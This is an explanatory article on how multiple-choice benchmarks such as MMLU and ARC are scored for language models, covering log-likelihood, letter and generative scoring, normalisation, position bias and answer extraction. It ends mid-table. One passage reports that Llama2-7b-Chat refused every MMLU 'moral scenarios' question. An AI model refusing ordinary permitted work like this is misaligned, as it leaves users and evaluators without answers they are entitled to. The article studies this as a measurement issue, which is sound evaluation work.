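# Log-likelihood and generative scoring of multiple-choice questions in language model evaluation

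## How one multiple-choice question can be scored in four ways

A multiple-choice benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, each with a few possible answers, one of them correct. Researchers report a model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. The questions and answer key don't specify how to determine which option a model picks. An evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the option letters or to the answer texts, or let the model write a reply and look for a choice in it. These methods can produce quite different accuracies for the same model.

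A dispute in 2023 drew wide attention to this. On 29 May, the Technology Innovation Institute announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) that its model Falcon 40B had reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Meta's larger LLaMA 65B. The company Hugging Face runs this public leaderboard, which ranks models that anyone can download. One of its four tests was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), and LLaMA's MMLU score on the leaderboard was well below the one in Meta's paper. Analytics India Magazine reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned Falcon's lead, and that another researcher, Yao Fu, ran MMLU separately and found LLaMA ahead.

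The explanation came in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. Three programs for running MMLU were in circulation. Meta had adapted the original code by the benchmark's makers. Stanford had its own version inside HELM, a large evaluation suite. The leaderboard relied on lm-eval, the open-source Language Model Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Hugging Face ran all three on the same models, with these results:

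| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B leads only in the last column. With the other two programs even the smaller LLaMA 30B finished above it.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software can generate text by repeatedly picking one of the likely tokens, adding it to the prompt and running the model again. It can also look up the probabilities of particular strings without generating any text.

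The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM had the model produce its most probable next token and gave a point only if that token was the correct letter. The January 2023 version of lm-eval compared the probabilities of the four full answers. The original code is a little more lenient than HELM. In Hugging Face's example, the model's most probable next word is "Zygote", so HELM awards no point, but the original code still awards one if the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

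The three programs also worded their prompts slightly differently (lm-eval, for instance, left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:"), so the table does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule. But the original code and HELM also used different prompts from each other, and their scores differed by at most two and a half points across the eight models Hugging Face tested. For LLaMA 65B, lm-eval's score was almost fifteen points away from both. The choice of strings to compare is a more likely cause of that gap than the prompt wording. Volunteers soon rewrote lm-eval's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard.

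### Why benchmarks offer options

Asking open questions would avoid the difficulty of reading off a choice, but evaluators often don't ask them because the answers are hard to mark. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop lm-eval, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. A model asked for an example of an igneous rock might write "obsidian", "volcanic glass", or "the black glassy stuff that forms when lava cools fast". All three deserve the mark, but a program that compares strings accepts only the first if the answer key is "obsidian". Marking them properly requires an automatic way to tell that two wordings mean the same thing, and the best tools for that are language models, which are also what is being tested. Human markers are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too.

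Multiple choice avoids the problem by limiting the answers to a short list, so that a program can check correctness. It avoids the problem completely only when the evaluator reads the model's probabilities for the options. If the model writes its reply freely, "C", "The answer is C." and "It must be obsidian" all express the same choice, so the evaluator needs a rule for answer extraction, which turns the reply into an option.

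Two benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, come up throughout the literature on scoring. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) released ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which has 7,787 science questions from school tests for children of about 8 to 13. Most have four options, and a few have three or five. The harder part, ARC-Challenge, contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched for matching sentences, and the other counted which words tend to occur together. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Its chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 25%. GPT-NeoX-20B's 26.2% under the original code therefore suggests no knowledge of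 the subjects, while its 33.3% under lm-eval suggests a little.

The models in the table are base models, trained only to predict text, whereas instruction-tuned models are also trained to follow requests and answer as an assistant. Given only an exam question, a base model may well continue with another question, because documents containing exam questions often do. Evaluators therefore usually put a few solved questions, called few-shot examples, before the real one to show the model what is wanted. MMLU evaluations customarily use five. These examples make the model less likely to produce something other than an answer, but it still can.

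### One question, four setups

An example question is "Which of these is an igneous rock?", with the options A. sand, B. a piece of chalk, and C. obsidian. The correct answer is C.

In cloze scoring the prompt leaves the options out:

```
Question: Which of these is an igneous rock?
Answer:
```

The evaluator scores " sand", " a piece of chalk" and " obsidian", each as a continuation of this prompt. "Which of these" now refers to nothing in the prompt. The model never receives the three candidates together, so only the evaluator compares them, after scoring.

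In letter scoring the prompt looks like an ordinary exam question:

```
Question: Which of these is an igneous rock?
A. sand
B. a piece of chalk
C. obsidian
Answer:
```

The strings to score are " A", " B" and " C". The leading space matters because most models use different tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, puts a space before each letter in the list of options so that the letter is the same token in the list and in the answer.

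Hybrid scoring keeps that second prompt and scores the answer texts (" sand", " a piece of chalk" and " obsidian"). lm-eval did roughly this with MMLU during the dispute, though accounts differ on whether the scored string included the letter. Hugging Face describes it as including the letter ("C. obsidian"), while Biderman and colleagues describe the old versions as scoring the answer text alone.

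Generative scoring usually lists the options too, often with an instruction:

```
Choose the correct option and reply with its letter.
Question: Which of these is an igneous rock?
A. sand
B. a piece of chalk
C. obsidian
Answer:
```

In generative scoring, the model writes until it reaches a stopping point, and the evaluator searches the text for a choice instead of scoring strings.

Papers use several names for these setups. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms symbol, hybrid and cloze scoring. Gu and colleagues call the version with letters MCF and the cloze version CF. In current versions of lm-eval, users can switch between setups by adding a suffix to a test's name. LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats* lists "@mcqa" for letters, "@cloze" and "@generate", but no ready-made hybrid. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture*,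 the first two use a type of request that returns a log-probability for each option, and the third uses one that returns text.

Cloze and letter scoring both entered common use in 2020, in tests of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, used cloze scoring for ARC. One of its prompts asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together, and then ends with "Answer:". The evaluators compared the probabilities of "dry palms", "wet palms" and two other answers, after adjusting for how common each answer is in general. According to Gu and colleagues, GPT-3 did much better with this format than with a list of options, because choosing a letter is unnatural for a model that has only learned to continue text.

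MMLU, which followed a few months later, compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on a subject, gives up to five solved examples and ends with "Answer:". The most probable of the four letters is taken as the model's prediction. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% this way, while the three smaller ones scored about 25%.

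For a while, scoring by letter remained uncommon. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) called cloze prompting near-universal. The only work they named that had listed the options was the papers on Gopher and Chinchilla and one study of medical questions. Biderman and colleagues trace the hybrid setup to the releases of GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon, so the leaderboard scored Falcon much as Falcon's own developers had.

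### From token probabilities to a choice

Cloze, letter and hybrid scoring all rest on one quantity, the log-likelihood of an answer. Write *x* for the prompt and *y* for the answer string, made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. Then

log P(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Multiplying the plain probabilities would rank the options in the same order. Software adds logarithms because the product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

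In the computation Biderman and colleagues describe, the software joins the prompt and one answer into a single sequence and runs the model on it once. One run is enough because the model predicts the next token at every position, using only the tokens up to that point. The prediction for the first answer token is at the position of the prompt's last token, the prediction for the second is at the position of the first answer token, and so on. (The software can leave the answer's final token out of the input, since nothing after it needs predicting.) The software then adds up the log-probabilities that these predictions give to the actual answer tokens. It repeats this for the other options and picks the one with the largest total.

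Suppose that a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "obsidian" into "obs" and "idian". In this invented example, "obs" has a log-probability of −5.9 after the cloze prompt, and "idian" has a log-probability of −0.4 after "obs", for a total of −6.3. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.3% for "obs", since an answer could begin in many ways, 67% for "idian", since not much else follows "obs", and 0.2% for the whole word. The model still gets the question right if the totals for "sand" and "a piece of chalk" are lower. Each further token adds another negative term, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, and evaluators often correct for this with normalisation, an adjustment for an answer's length or for how common it is.

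Letter scoring has only one term per option. Suppose the log-probabilities, again invented, are −1.6 for A, −2.1 for B and −0.9 for C. C has the largest, so it is chosen. As probabilities these are about 20%, 12% and 41%, which leaves 27% for all the other tokens in the vocabulary. Letter scoring ignores that remainder. Here the choice is unaffected, because no token within the 27% can be more probable than C, so a model writing its most probable token would also have written C. If the three letters together had only 10% of the probability, letter scoring would still choose one of them, but the written reply might start with some other token.

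The setups also differ in how much computation they need. When every letter is a single token, one run on the prompt gives the probabilities of all the letters, because the prediction at the last position covers the whole vocabulary. Scoring full answers takes up to one run per option, since each answer is a different sequence. Short answers can reduce the number of runs slightly. If "sand" is a single token, its log-probability can be read from the run for "obsidian", at the last position of the prompt, so the example needs two runs instead of three. On MMLU's test set of about 14,000 four-option questions, letter scoring takes about 14,000 runs and scoring the answer texts takes up to 56,000. One kind of normalisation, which scores every answer a second time without its question, can double the second figure, as Robinson and colleagues point out. In generative scoring, the amount of computation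 depends on the length of the reply, because the model produces its tokens one after another.

An evaluator can only read probabilities that the model's owner makes available. Anyone running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can see all of them, but many commercial models return only text. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, give this as the reason their leaderboard has models write the letter. Anthropic's Claude 3 replied in whole sentences until they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of three-option questions in higher mathematics, ranks the options by log-likelihood for open-weight models and uses written replies for closed ones. A gap between an open and a closed model on that benchmark could therefore come partly from the scoring.

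## Scoring answer texts and scoring letters: what each measures and where each fails

Raw cloze scoring favours common words as well as short answers. "Sand" appears far more often in ordinary writing than "obsidian", so a model will tend to give it a higher probability after almost any question, including one about igneous rock. Normalisation corrects for one or both effects, and the choice of normalisation rule can change which answer scores highest.

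### Four rules for comparing answers

For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, evaluators use these scores:

- Raw: log P(*y* | *x*), with no adjustment.
- Per token: log P(*y* | *x*) divided by the number of tokens in *y*.
- Per character or byte: log P(*y* | *x*) divided by the length of *y* in characters or bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, so the two usually agree in English.
- Pointwise mutual information (PMI): log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*y* | *x*₀), where *x*₀ is a prompt without the question, such as the word "Answer:" alone.

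Here they are on the igneous rock question, with invented numbers:

| | sand | a piece of chalk | obsidian | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-likelihood | −4.0 | −10.2 | −6.3 | sand |
| Tokens | 1 | 4 | 2 | |
| Per token | −4.00 | −2.55 | −3.15 | chalk |
| Characters, with leading space | 5 | 17 | 9 | |
| Per character | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.70 | chalk |
| Log-likelihood without the question | −7.0 | −12.2 | −13.3 | |
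| PMI | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | obsidian |

Raw scoring picks "sand", which is short and common. Dividing by length picks "a piece of chalk", because easily predicted words raise a long answer's average. After "a piece", for example, the word "of" barely lowers the total log-probability but still adds to the length. Only PMI picks "obsidian", because it measures how much the question raises each answer's probability. The question makes "obsidian" about 1,100 times more probable (e to the power 7), "sand" about 20 times and "a piece of chalk" about 7 times.

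The per-token score also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose another model splits "obsidian" into three tokens but gives the whole word the same log-likelihood of −6.3. The per-token score rises to −2.1, and "obsidian" becomes the chosen answer. EleutherAI cites this dependence as its reason for leaving per-token scores out of lm-eval, which reports raw accuracy as "acc" and per-byte accuracy as "acc_norm". Averaging over tokens can also overcorrect for length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of verb agreement, compared two-token singular verbs with one-token plural forms. After the early stages of training, the two-token verb always had the higher per-token average.

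On real benchmarks no rule wins everywhere. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, compared raw, per-token and PMI scoring on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. These are some of their results for the largest GPT-3, without solved examples:

| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
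| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

PMI scored best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model. Holtzman and colleagues have plausible explanations for the exceptions. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, which tend to be on topic but odd in themselves. How natural an ending sounds is therefore a good clue to the right answer, and PMI removes much of it. Many of ARC-Easy's correct answers are stock textbook phrases, so it helps to prefer phrases that are likely even without the question.

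### Surface-form competition

Holtzman and colleagues explain PMI's success by surface-form competition. A model spreads its probability over all possible strings, including many that mean the same thing. One benchmark question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give much higher probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. The probability on "bathtub" doesn't count toward the correct option, so the wrong option "puddle" can win even if the model puts most of its probability on baths of some kind. Likewise, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is reworded as "U.S. of A." PMI compensates because "whirlpool bath" and "U.S. of A." are also improbable without the question.

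Holtzman and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing the questions in COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects. Normally the evaluator scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored string is the same for both options, so differences in wording can't favour either one, and raw, per-token and PMI scoring necessarily agree. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason for raw scoring's lower results, but their data only partly support this. If it were the main reason, accuracy on the reversed questions should be about the same as PMI accuracy on the originals, but for three of the four GPT-3 sizes it is closer to the raw score. The largest model got 85.2% with raw scoring, 89.2% with PMI and 83.6% on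 the reversed questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences may simply be less natural.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) show when competition can change which option is chosen. Synonyms can hold at most the probability that isn't on the listed options. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition can't have changed the choice. With 55% on "whirlpool bath" and 35% on "puddle", the remaining 10% is less than the 20-point gap, so it couldn't reverse the order. In the igneous rock example, the three options have only about 2% between them, so competition could easily decide the result.

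Listing the options in the prompt, with a solved example or two, moves most of the probability onto the options. For the instruction-tuned models Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, two examples were enough to rule out any effect of competition on at least 95% of questions. But accuracy didn't always improve, and it fell substantially in the base models OPT 30B and GPT-3 Curie when the prompt listed the options. PMI helped when the prompt left the options out, but generally hurt the models that did better with them listed. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out a bias in PMI itself, which is that an answer that fits many different questions gets a lower score than it should.

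### Spaces, wording and missing rivals

Cloze scoring is also sensitive to where the prompt ends and the answer begins. Software usually tokenizes the two separately and joins the results, which may produce different tokens from those the model saw for the same text in training. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it. If the prompt ends with a space, an answer such as "obsidian" has to start without one, which makes an unusual token sequence. lm-eval therefore moves a space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer, as Biderman and colleagues explain.

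The placement of the space before the answer also affects letter scoring. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on MMLU, once with the space in the prompt and once with it attached to the letter. Attaching it raised every model's accuracy, by at most 2.5 points, and changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space attached. On HellaSwag, attaching the space raised the Qwen model's accuracy by more than 11 points.

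The benchmark's wording also affects scores, and normalisation doesn't fix that. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) compares two English models trained on the same documents in different words, one on the original text and the other on a version machine-translated into Spanish and back. The two should know much the same things, but with raw scoring the model trained on the original led by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag. In a similar comparison of an English and a Spanish model on ARC-Easy, the English model led by 5.3 points with raw scoring, 5.9 with per-character normalisation, 8.0 with per-token normalisation and 4.4 with PMI.

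To fix this, ParaEval has another language model write several paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and gives each option the log-likelihood of its best-scoring version. The gap between the two English models shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and on HellaSwag the model trained on the retranslated text moved 1.3 points ahead. The method can also lower scores. The model trained on the original text dropped from 72.3% to 70.4% on ARC-Easy, apparently because clumsy wording had made some wrong answers easy to reject.

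Janeiro and colleagues also paraphrased only the correct answers, which raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points in the smallest models. They take this as a sign that many errors come from mismatched phrasing. This result is weaker evidence than the shrinking gaps, because scoring several phrasings of one option and keeping the best score can only help that option, whether or not the model knows the answer.

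Cloze scoring doesn't work for "none of the above", even if the option is paraphrased, because the prompt doesn't include the other options. The score reflects little more than how common the phrase is after such questions. Holtzman and colleagues concede that PMI has the same limitation with "all of the above".

### What changes with letters

Letter scoring avoids most of these problems. The model can compare the options, and "none of the above" has something to refer to. Scores don't need to be adjusted for length because each scored answer is normally one token. But the model must also link its chosen option to the right label, and weaker models often can't.

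Biderman and colleagues measured the difference using base models from 2022 and 2023, with no solved examples in the prompt. For MMLU, they compared letter scoring with hybrid scoring, in which the model sees the options but the evaluator scores the text of each option. The margins show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, letters |
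|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 ± 2.8% | 26.6 ± 2.5% | 27.6 ± 0.7% | 24.5 ± 0.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 ± 2.8% | 25.9 ± 2.5% | 29.1 ± 0.8% | 25.4 ± 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 ± 2.8% | 42.8 ± 2.8% | 39.8 ± 0.8% | 41.3 ± 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 ± 2.9% | 72.4 ± 2.6% | 48.3 ± 0.8% | 58.6 ± 0.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 ± 2.8% | 81.3 ± 2.2% | 59.7 ± 0.8% | 67.1 ± 0.7% |

On ARC-Challenge, the models rank in nearly the same order with cloze scoring and letter scoring, but the gaps between them differ. Llama-2-7B leads Falcon-7B by about 3 points with cloze scoring, which is within the margin of error, and by 17 points with letter scoring. Mistral-7B's lead over Llama-2-7B grows from 7 points to 30.

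Testing a model in only one format can be misleading. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy with cloze scoring but 26.5%, about chance, with letter scoring. Biderman and colleagues read the model's outputs and found that it wasn't following the letter format. EleutherAI had trained the model on its own dataset, the Pile. If letter scoring had been the standard from 2020, they write, researchers could well have decided that the dataset was worthless and wasted a lot of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

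### Position preference

A model that can't link content to labels may favour a particular letter or position in the list. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. One of their benchmarks, HaluEval, pairs a correct answer with a made-up one and always lists the correct one first. When scored on letters, SmolLM2-135M got 97.5% in the original order and 0.5% with the options reversed, because it chose the first option nearly every time. Its cloze score of 47.6%, close to the chance level of 50%, suggests that it couldn't tell the answers apart. TinyLlama-1.1B leaned towards the second option, scoring 18.8% in the original order and 80.2% in reverse.

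Abbas and colleagues measured how model scores change under quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. They ran every model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. For SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, the measured effect depended on the scoring method. Going from 16 to 4 bits raised accuracy by 9.8 points with per-token cloze scoring and lowered it by 13.6 points with letter scoring. Raw cloze scoring showed almost no change (+0.8 points), and averaging the letter score over both answer orders still gave a drop of 7.3 points.

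Across 64 such before-and-after comparisons, the changes under cloze and letter scoring had a correlation of only 0.10. Random noise would keep the correlation below 1 even if both methods measured the same thing, so Abbas and colleagues estimated the ceiling by splitting the questions into random halves and checking how well each method agreed with itself. The ceiling was about 0.77. When they rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, the correlation still reached only 0.13, so position preference can't be the whole explanation. Someone who reports the effect of compression from one format alone may get its direction wrong.

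Position preference generally weakens as models grow, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), though solved examples in the prompt made it worse in some models, including the large DeepSeek-V3.2. Models with similar total scores can also prefer different positions. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants of Mistral 7B that answered 109 and 113 of 250 questions correctly on the same task. One was about 30 points better where the correct answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better where it was C. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues kept the prompts identical and scored either the option texts or the labels. When they scored the labels, success depended more on which option was correct.

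### Which format suits which questions

The better format varies with the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, ran 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on eight benchmarks without solved examples, and averaged the results:

| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze, per token |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
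| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Scoring letters worked better on exam-style questions, while cloze scoring worked better on the last three benchmarks, where the task is to continue or complete ordinary text, much as in a base model's training. The prompts may explain some of the cloze deficit on exam questions. In the MMLU example that Lee and colleagues print, the answer follows the question without the usual "Answer:" in between.

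They also trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question, and accuracy rose. But the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer, so the higher scores aren't necessarily evidence of knowledge that a fixed format failed to measure.

*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) argues that ARC-Challenge looked hard for years largely because evaluators didn't show models the answer options. One question asks which of several options most likely has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if they include a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimated that 31% can hardly be answered without seeing the options. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 64% to 93% when the prompt listed them.

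The hidden options can't explain all of that gain. Guessing already gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so the 31% could add only about 23 of the 29 points. The rest must come from questions that a model could answer without seeing the alternatives, perhaps through the effects of length and wording.

Borchmann also found that developers had changed format without announcing it. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC-Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of more than 35 points. When Borchmann measured both models in the same format, the gain was about 7 points with the options hidden (57.4% to 64.2%) and about 12 with them shown (79.6% to 91.3%).

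For capable models on exam questions, this is a strong case for showing the options. Borchmann makes exceptions for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where scoring the text is the natural choice. The argument is much weaker for small base models, which may score at chance with letters regardless of what they know. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for the setups most useful to developers during early training, with scores that rise steadily, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. For base models with 2 billion parameters, cloze scoring met these criteria better than scoring letters did. Letters became more competitive in models with 7 billion or more parameters.

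The choice between cloze and letter scoring can affect which training data a developer picks. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models that differ only in their training text, using one setup with cloze scoring and another with letter scoring. The two rankings were largely the reverse of each other, and the web collection MADLAD-400 came first with the cloze setup and last with the letter setup. The setups also differed in normalisation and in how they combined scores, so the reversal can't be attributed to the format alone.

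## Letting the model write its answer and extracting the choice

Evaluators now usually let an instruction-tuned model write a reply instead of comparing probabilities. Lambert says in the course lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that this has been standard since about 2024.

### From prompt to mark

The prompt often prescribes the form of the answer. For MMLU, the developers of the open model Tülu 3 asked for concise reasoning and told the model twice to finish with the phrase "Therefore, the answer is (ANSWER_LETTER)".

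The decoding settings determine how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the score changes from run to run. Some reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, need sampling to reach their best scores. Lambert reports a standard deviation between runs of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

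The model writes until it produces an end marker or reaches a token limit, and a low limit can sharply reduce measured accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers and no options to choose from, and changed only the limit. Accuracy was 0.08% at 8 tokens, because the limit cut off every reply, and 93.18% at 1,024 tokens.

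Finally, a program extracts a choice from the reply and compares it with the answer key. Here are five replies to the igneous rock question, where C (obsidian) is correct, and what three simple rules make of them:

| Reply | Whole reply is one letter | Letter after "answer is" | Last capital letter standing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | none | C |
| The answer is C. | none | C | C |
| The answer is C, because A and B aren't igneous. | none | C | B |
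| The answer is obsidian. | none | none | none |
| A possible answer is obsidian. | none | none | A |

All five replies are correct, but no rule gets more than two of them right. "The answer is obsidian" contains no option letter, and evaluators commonly mark a reply wrong when extraction fails. A rule that also searched for the option texts would find this answer, but it could go wrong on a reply that mentions chalk before giving obsidian as the answer.

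A reply that gives a letter makes sense only if the prompt listed the options. If it didn't, the evaluator has to compare the content of the reply with the correct answer. The task is also harder for the model, since it must come up with an answer instead of recognising one.

### Why evaluators put up with this

Users of an assistant receive written replies, and writing also lets the model reason before it chooses an answer. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models on MMLU, first by comparing answer probabilities without any reasoning and then by extracting answers from replies with reasoning. Every model scored higher with the second method, by between 3.7 points (Qwen3-32B, from 78.4% to 82.1%) and 11.8 points (a Llama 8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, from 53.0% to 64.8%). Extraction failures counted as errors, so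 the benefit of reasoning may be larger than these gains.

Evaluators often have to use generative scoring because many commercial interfaces return only text. Biderman and colleagues point out that generative scoring adds variance from prompt wording and answer extraction.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* reports likelihood scores for open models and generation scores for closed ones in the same table. The likelihood scores are averaged per token. For generation, the prompt lists the three options and requires a number inside a tag, and any other reply counts as wrong. Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, scored 89.4%, between the closed models Gemini 3 Flash (86.5%) and GPT-5 (90.6%). Changing the scoring method can easily move a model's score by more than these gaps, so the table doesn't show how the three rank. Scoring the open models by generation too would have put all the models on a common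 basis, since every model can produce text.

The dataset's developers prefer likelihood when it's available because it needs no extraction and gives the same result every time. There is some evidence that its scores are also steadier. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "You are a migrant" before MMLU questions and scored Llama 3.1 8B both ways. The average standard deviation of its accuracy was 1.3 points with likelihood and 2.0 with generation. But steadier scores are of little use if they're based on choices the model wouldn't make when writing its answer.

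### When the letters and the written answer disagree

Suppose an instruction-tuned model answers the igneous rock question with "The answer is obsidian." For the first word of its reply, it might give 70% probability to "The", 5% to "A", 3% to "C" and 0.5% to "B" (invented numbers). Letter scoring compares only the letters, so it returns A, which is wrong. The "A" may not even refer to an option, since it can also be the first word of a sentence. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C". Its remedy, output prefilling, is to write the opening words of the reply for the model so that a letter naturally comes next.

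Two 2024 studies measured how often this kind of mismatch happens. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave four instruction-tuned models MMLU questions without solved examples and told them to reply with only a single letter. The researchers used a specially trained classifier to extract the choice from each written reply, then compared it with the letter that had the highest first-token probability.

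| Model | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer | Replies where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Gemma is the worst of the four models when scored on its first token but the second best when scored on its written answers. Part of the reason is that it usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter was the third token. Reading the probabilities at the third token made its choices slightly more stable when the question's wording or the order of the options changed, but the written answers were still more stable.

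Refusals also cause mismatches. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero there, while letter scoring still assigned it an answer to each question. Which result is more useful depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the model's knowledge or its behavior. On survey questions about public issues, where refusals are more common, the two methods disagreed on up to 66.2% of this model's answers. The methods agreed more often for larger models, and on MMLU the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a mismatch rate of 13.2% and an accuracy gap of 1.7 points.

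The problem can still be severe with newer models. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Generation gave 77.2% without solved examples and 75.2% with five. Conventional likelihood scoring, with five examples and a plain-text prompt, gave 75.8%. The fourth method used a chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, and compared the letters' probabilities at the first position after it. That gave 21.1%, which is below chance. Since the same model scored above 75% with the other three methods, the likely cause is that the letter didn't come at the position being scored.

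Likelihood and generation can agree closely for a modern model if the prompt format suits the scoring. Whether the chat template causes trouble depends on the model. Generation and letter scoring with the template differed by 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B, and Verma didn't establish why.

### Extraction is part of the measurement

Reasoning models make extraction harder because their replies are long and mention several options. Jo and colleagues compared five extraction rules on five such models and found that the models' ranking on MMLU depended on the rule. Under a strict rule that requires wording such as "The answer is", Qwen3-8B came first, ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. Under a more tolerant version, Qwen3-14B came first and Qwen3-8B third.

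The scores themselves moved much further on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with up to ten options:

| Extraction method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict phrase | 15.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| Tolerant phrase | 68.4% | 65.2% | 64.2% |
| Last single capital letter | 66.8% | 63.4% | 62.0% |
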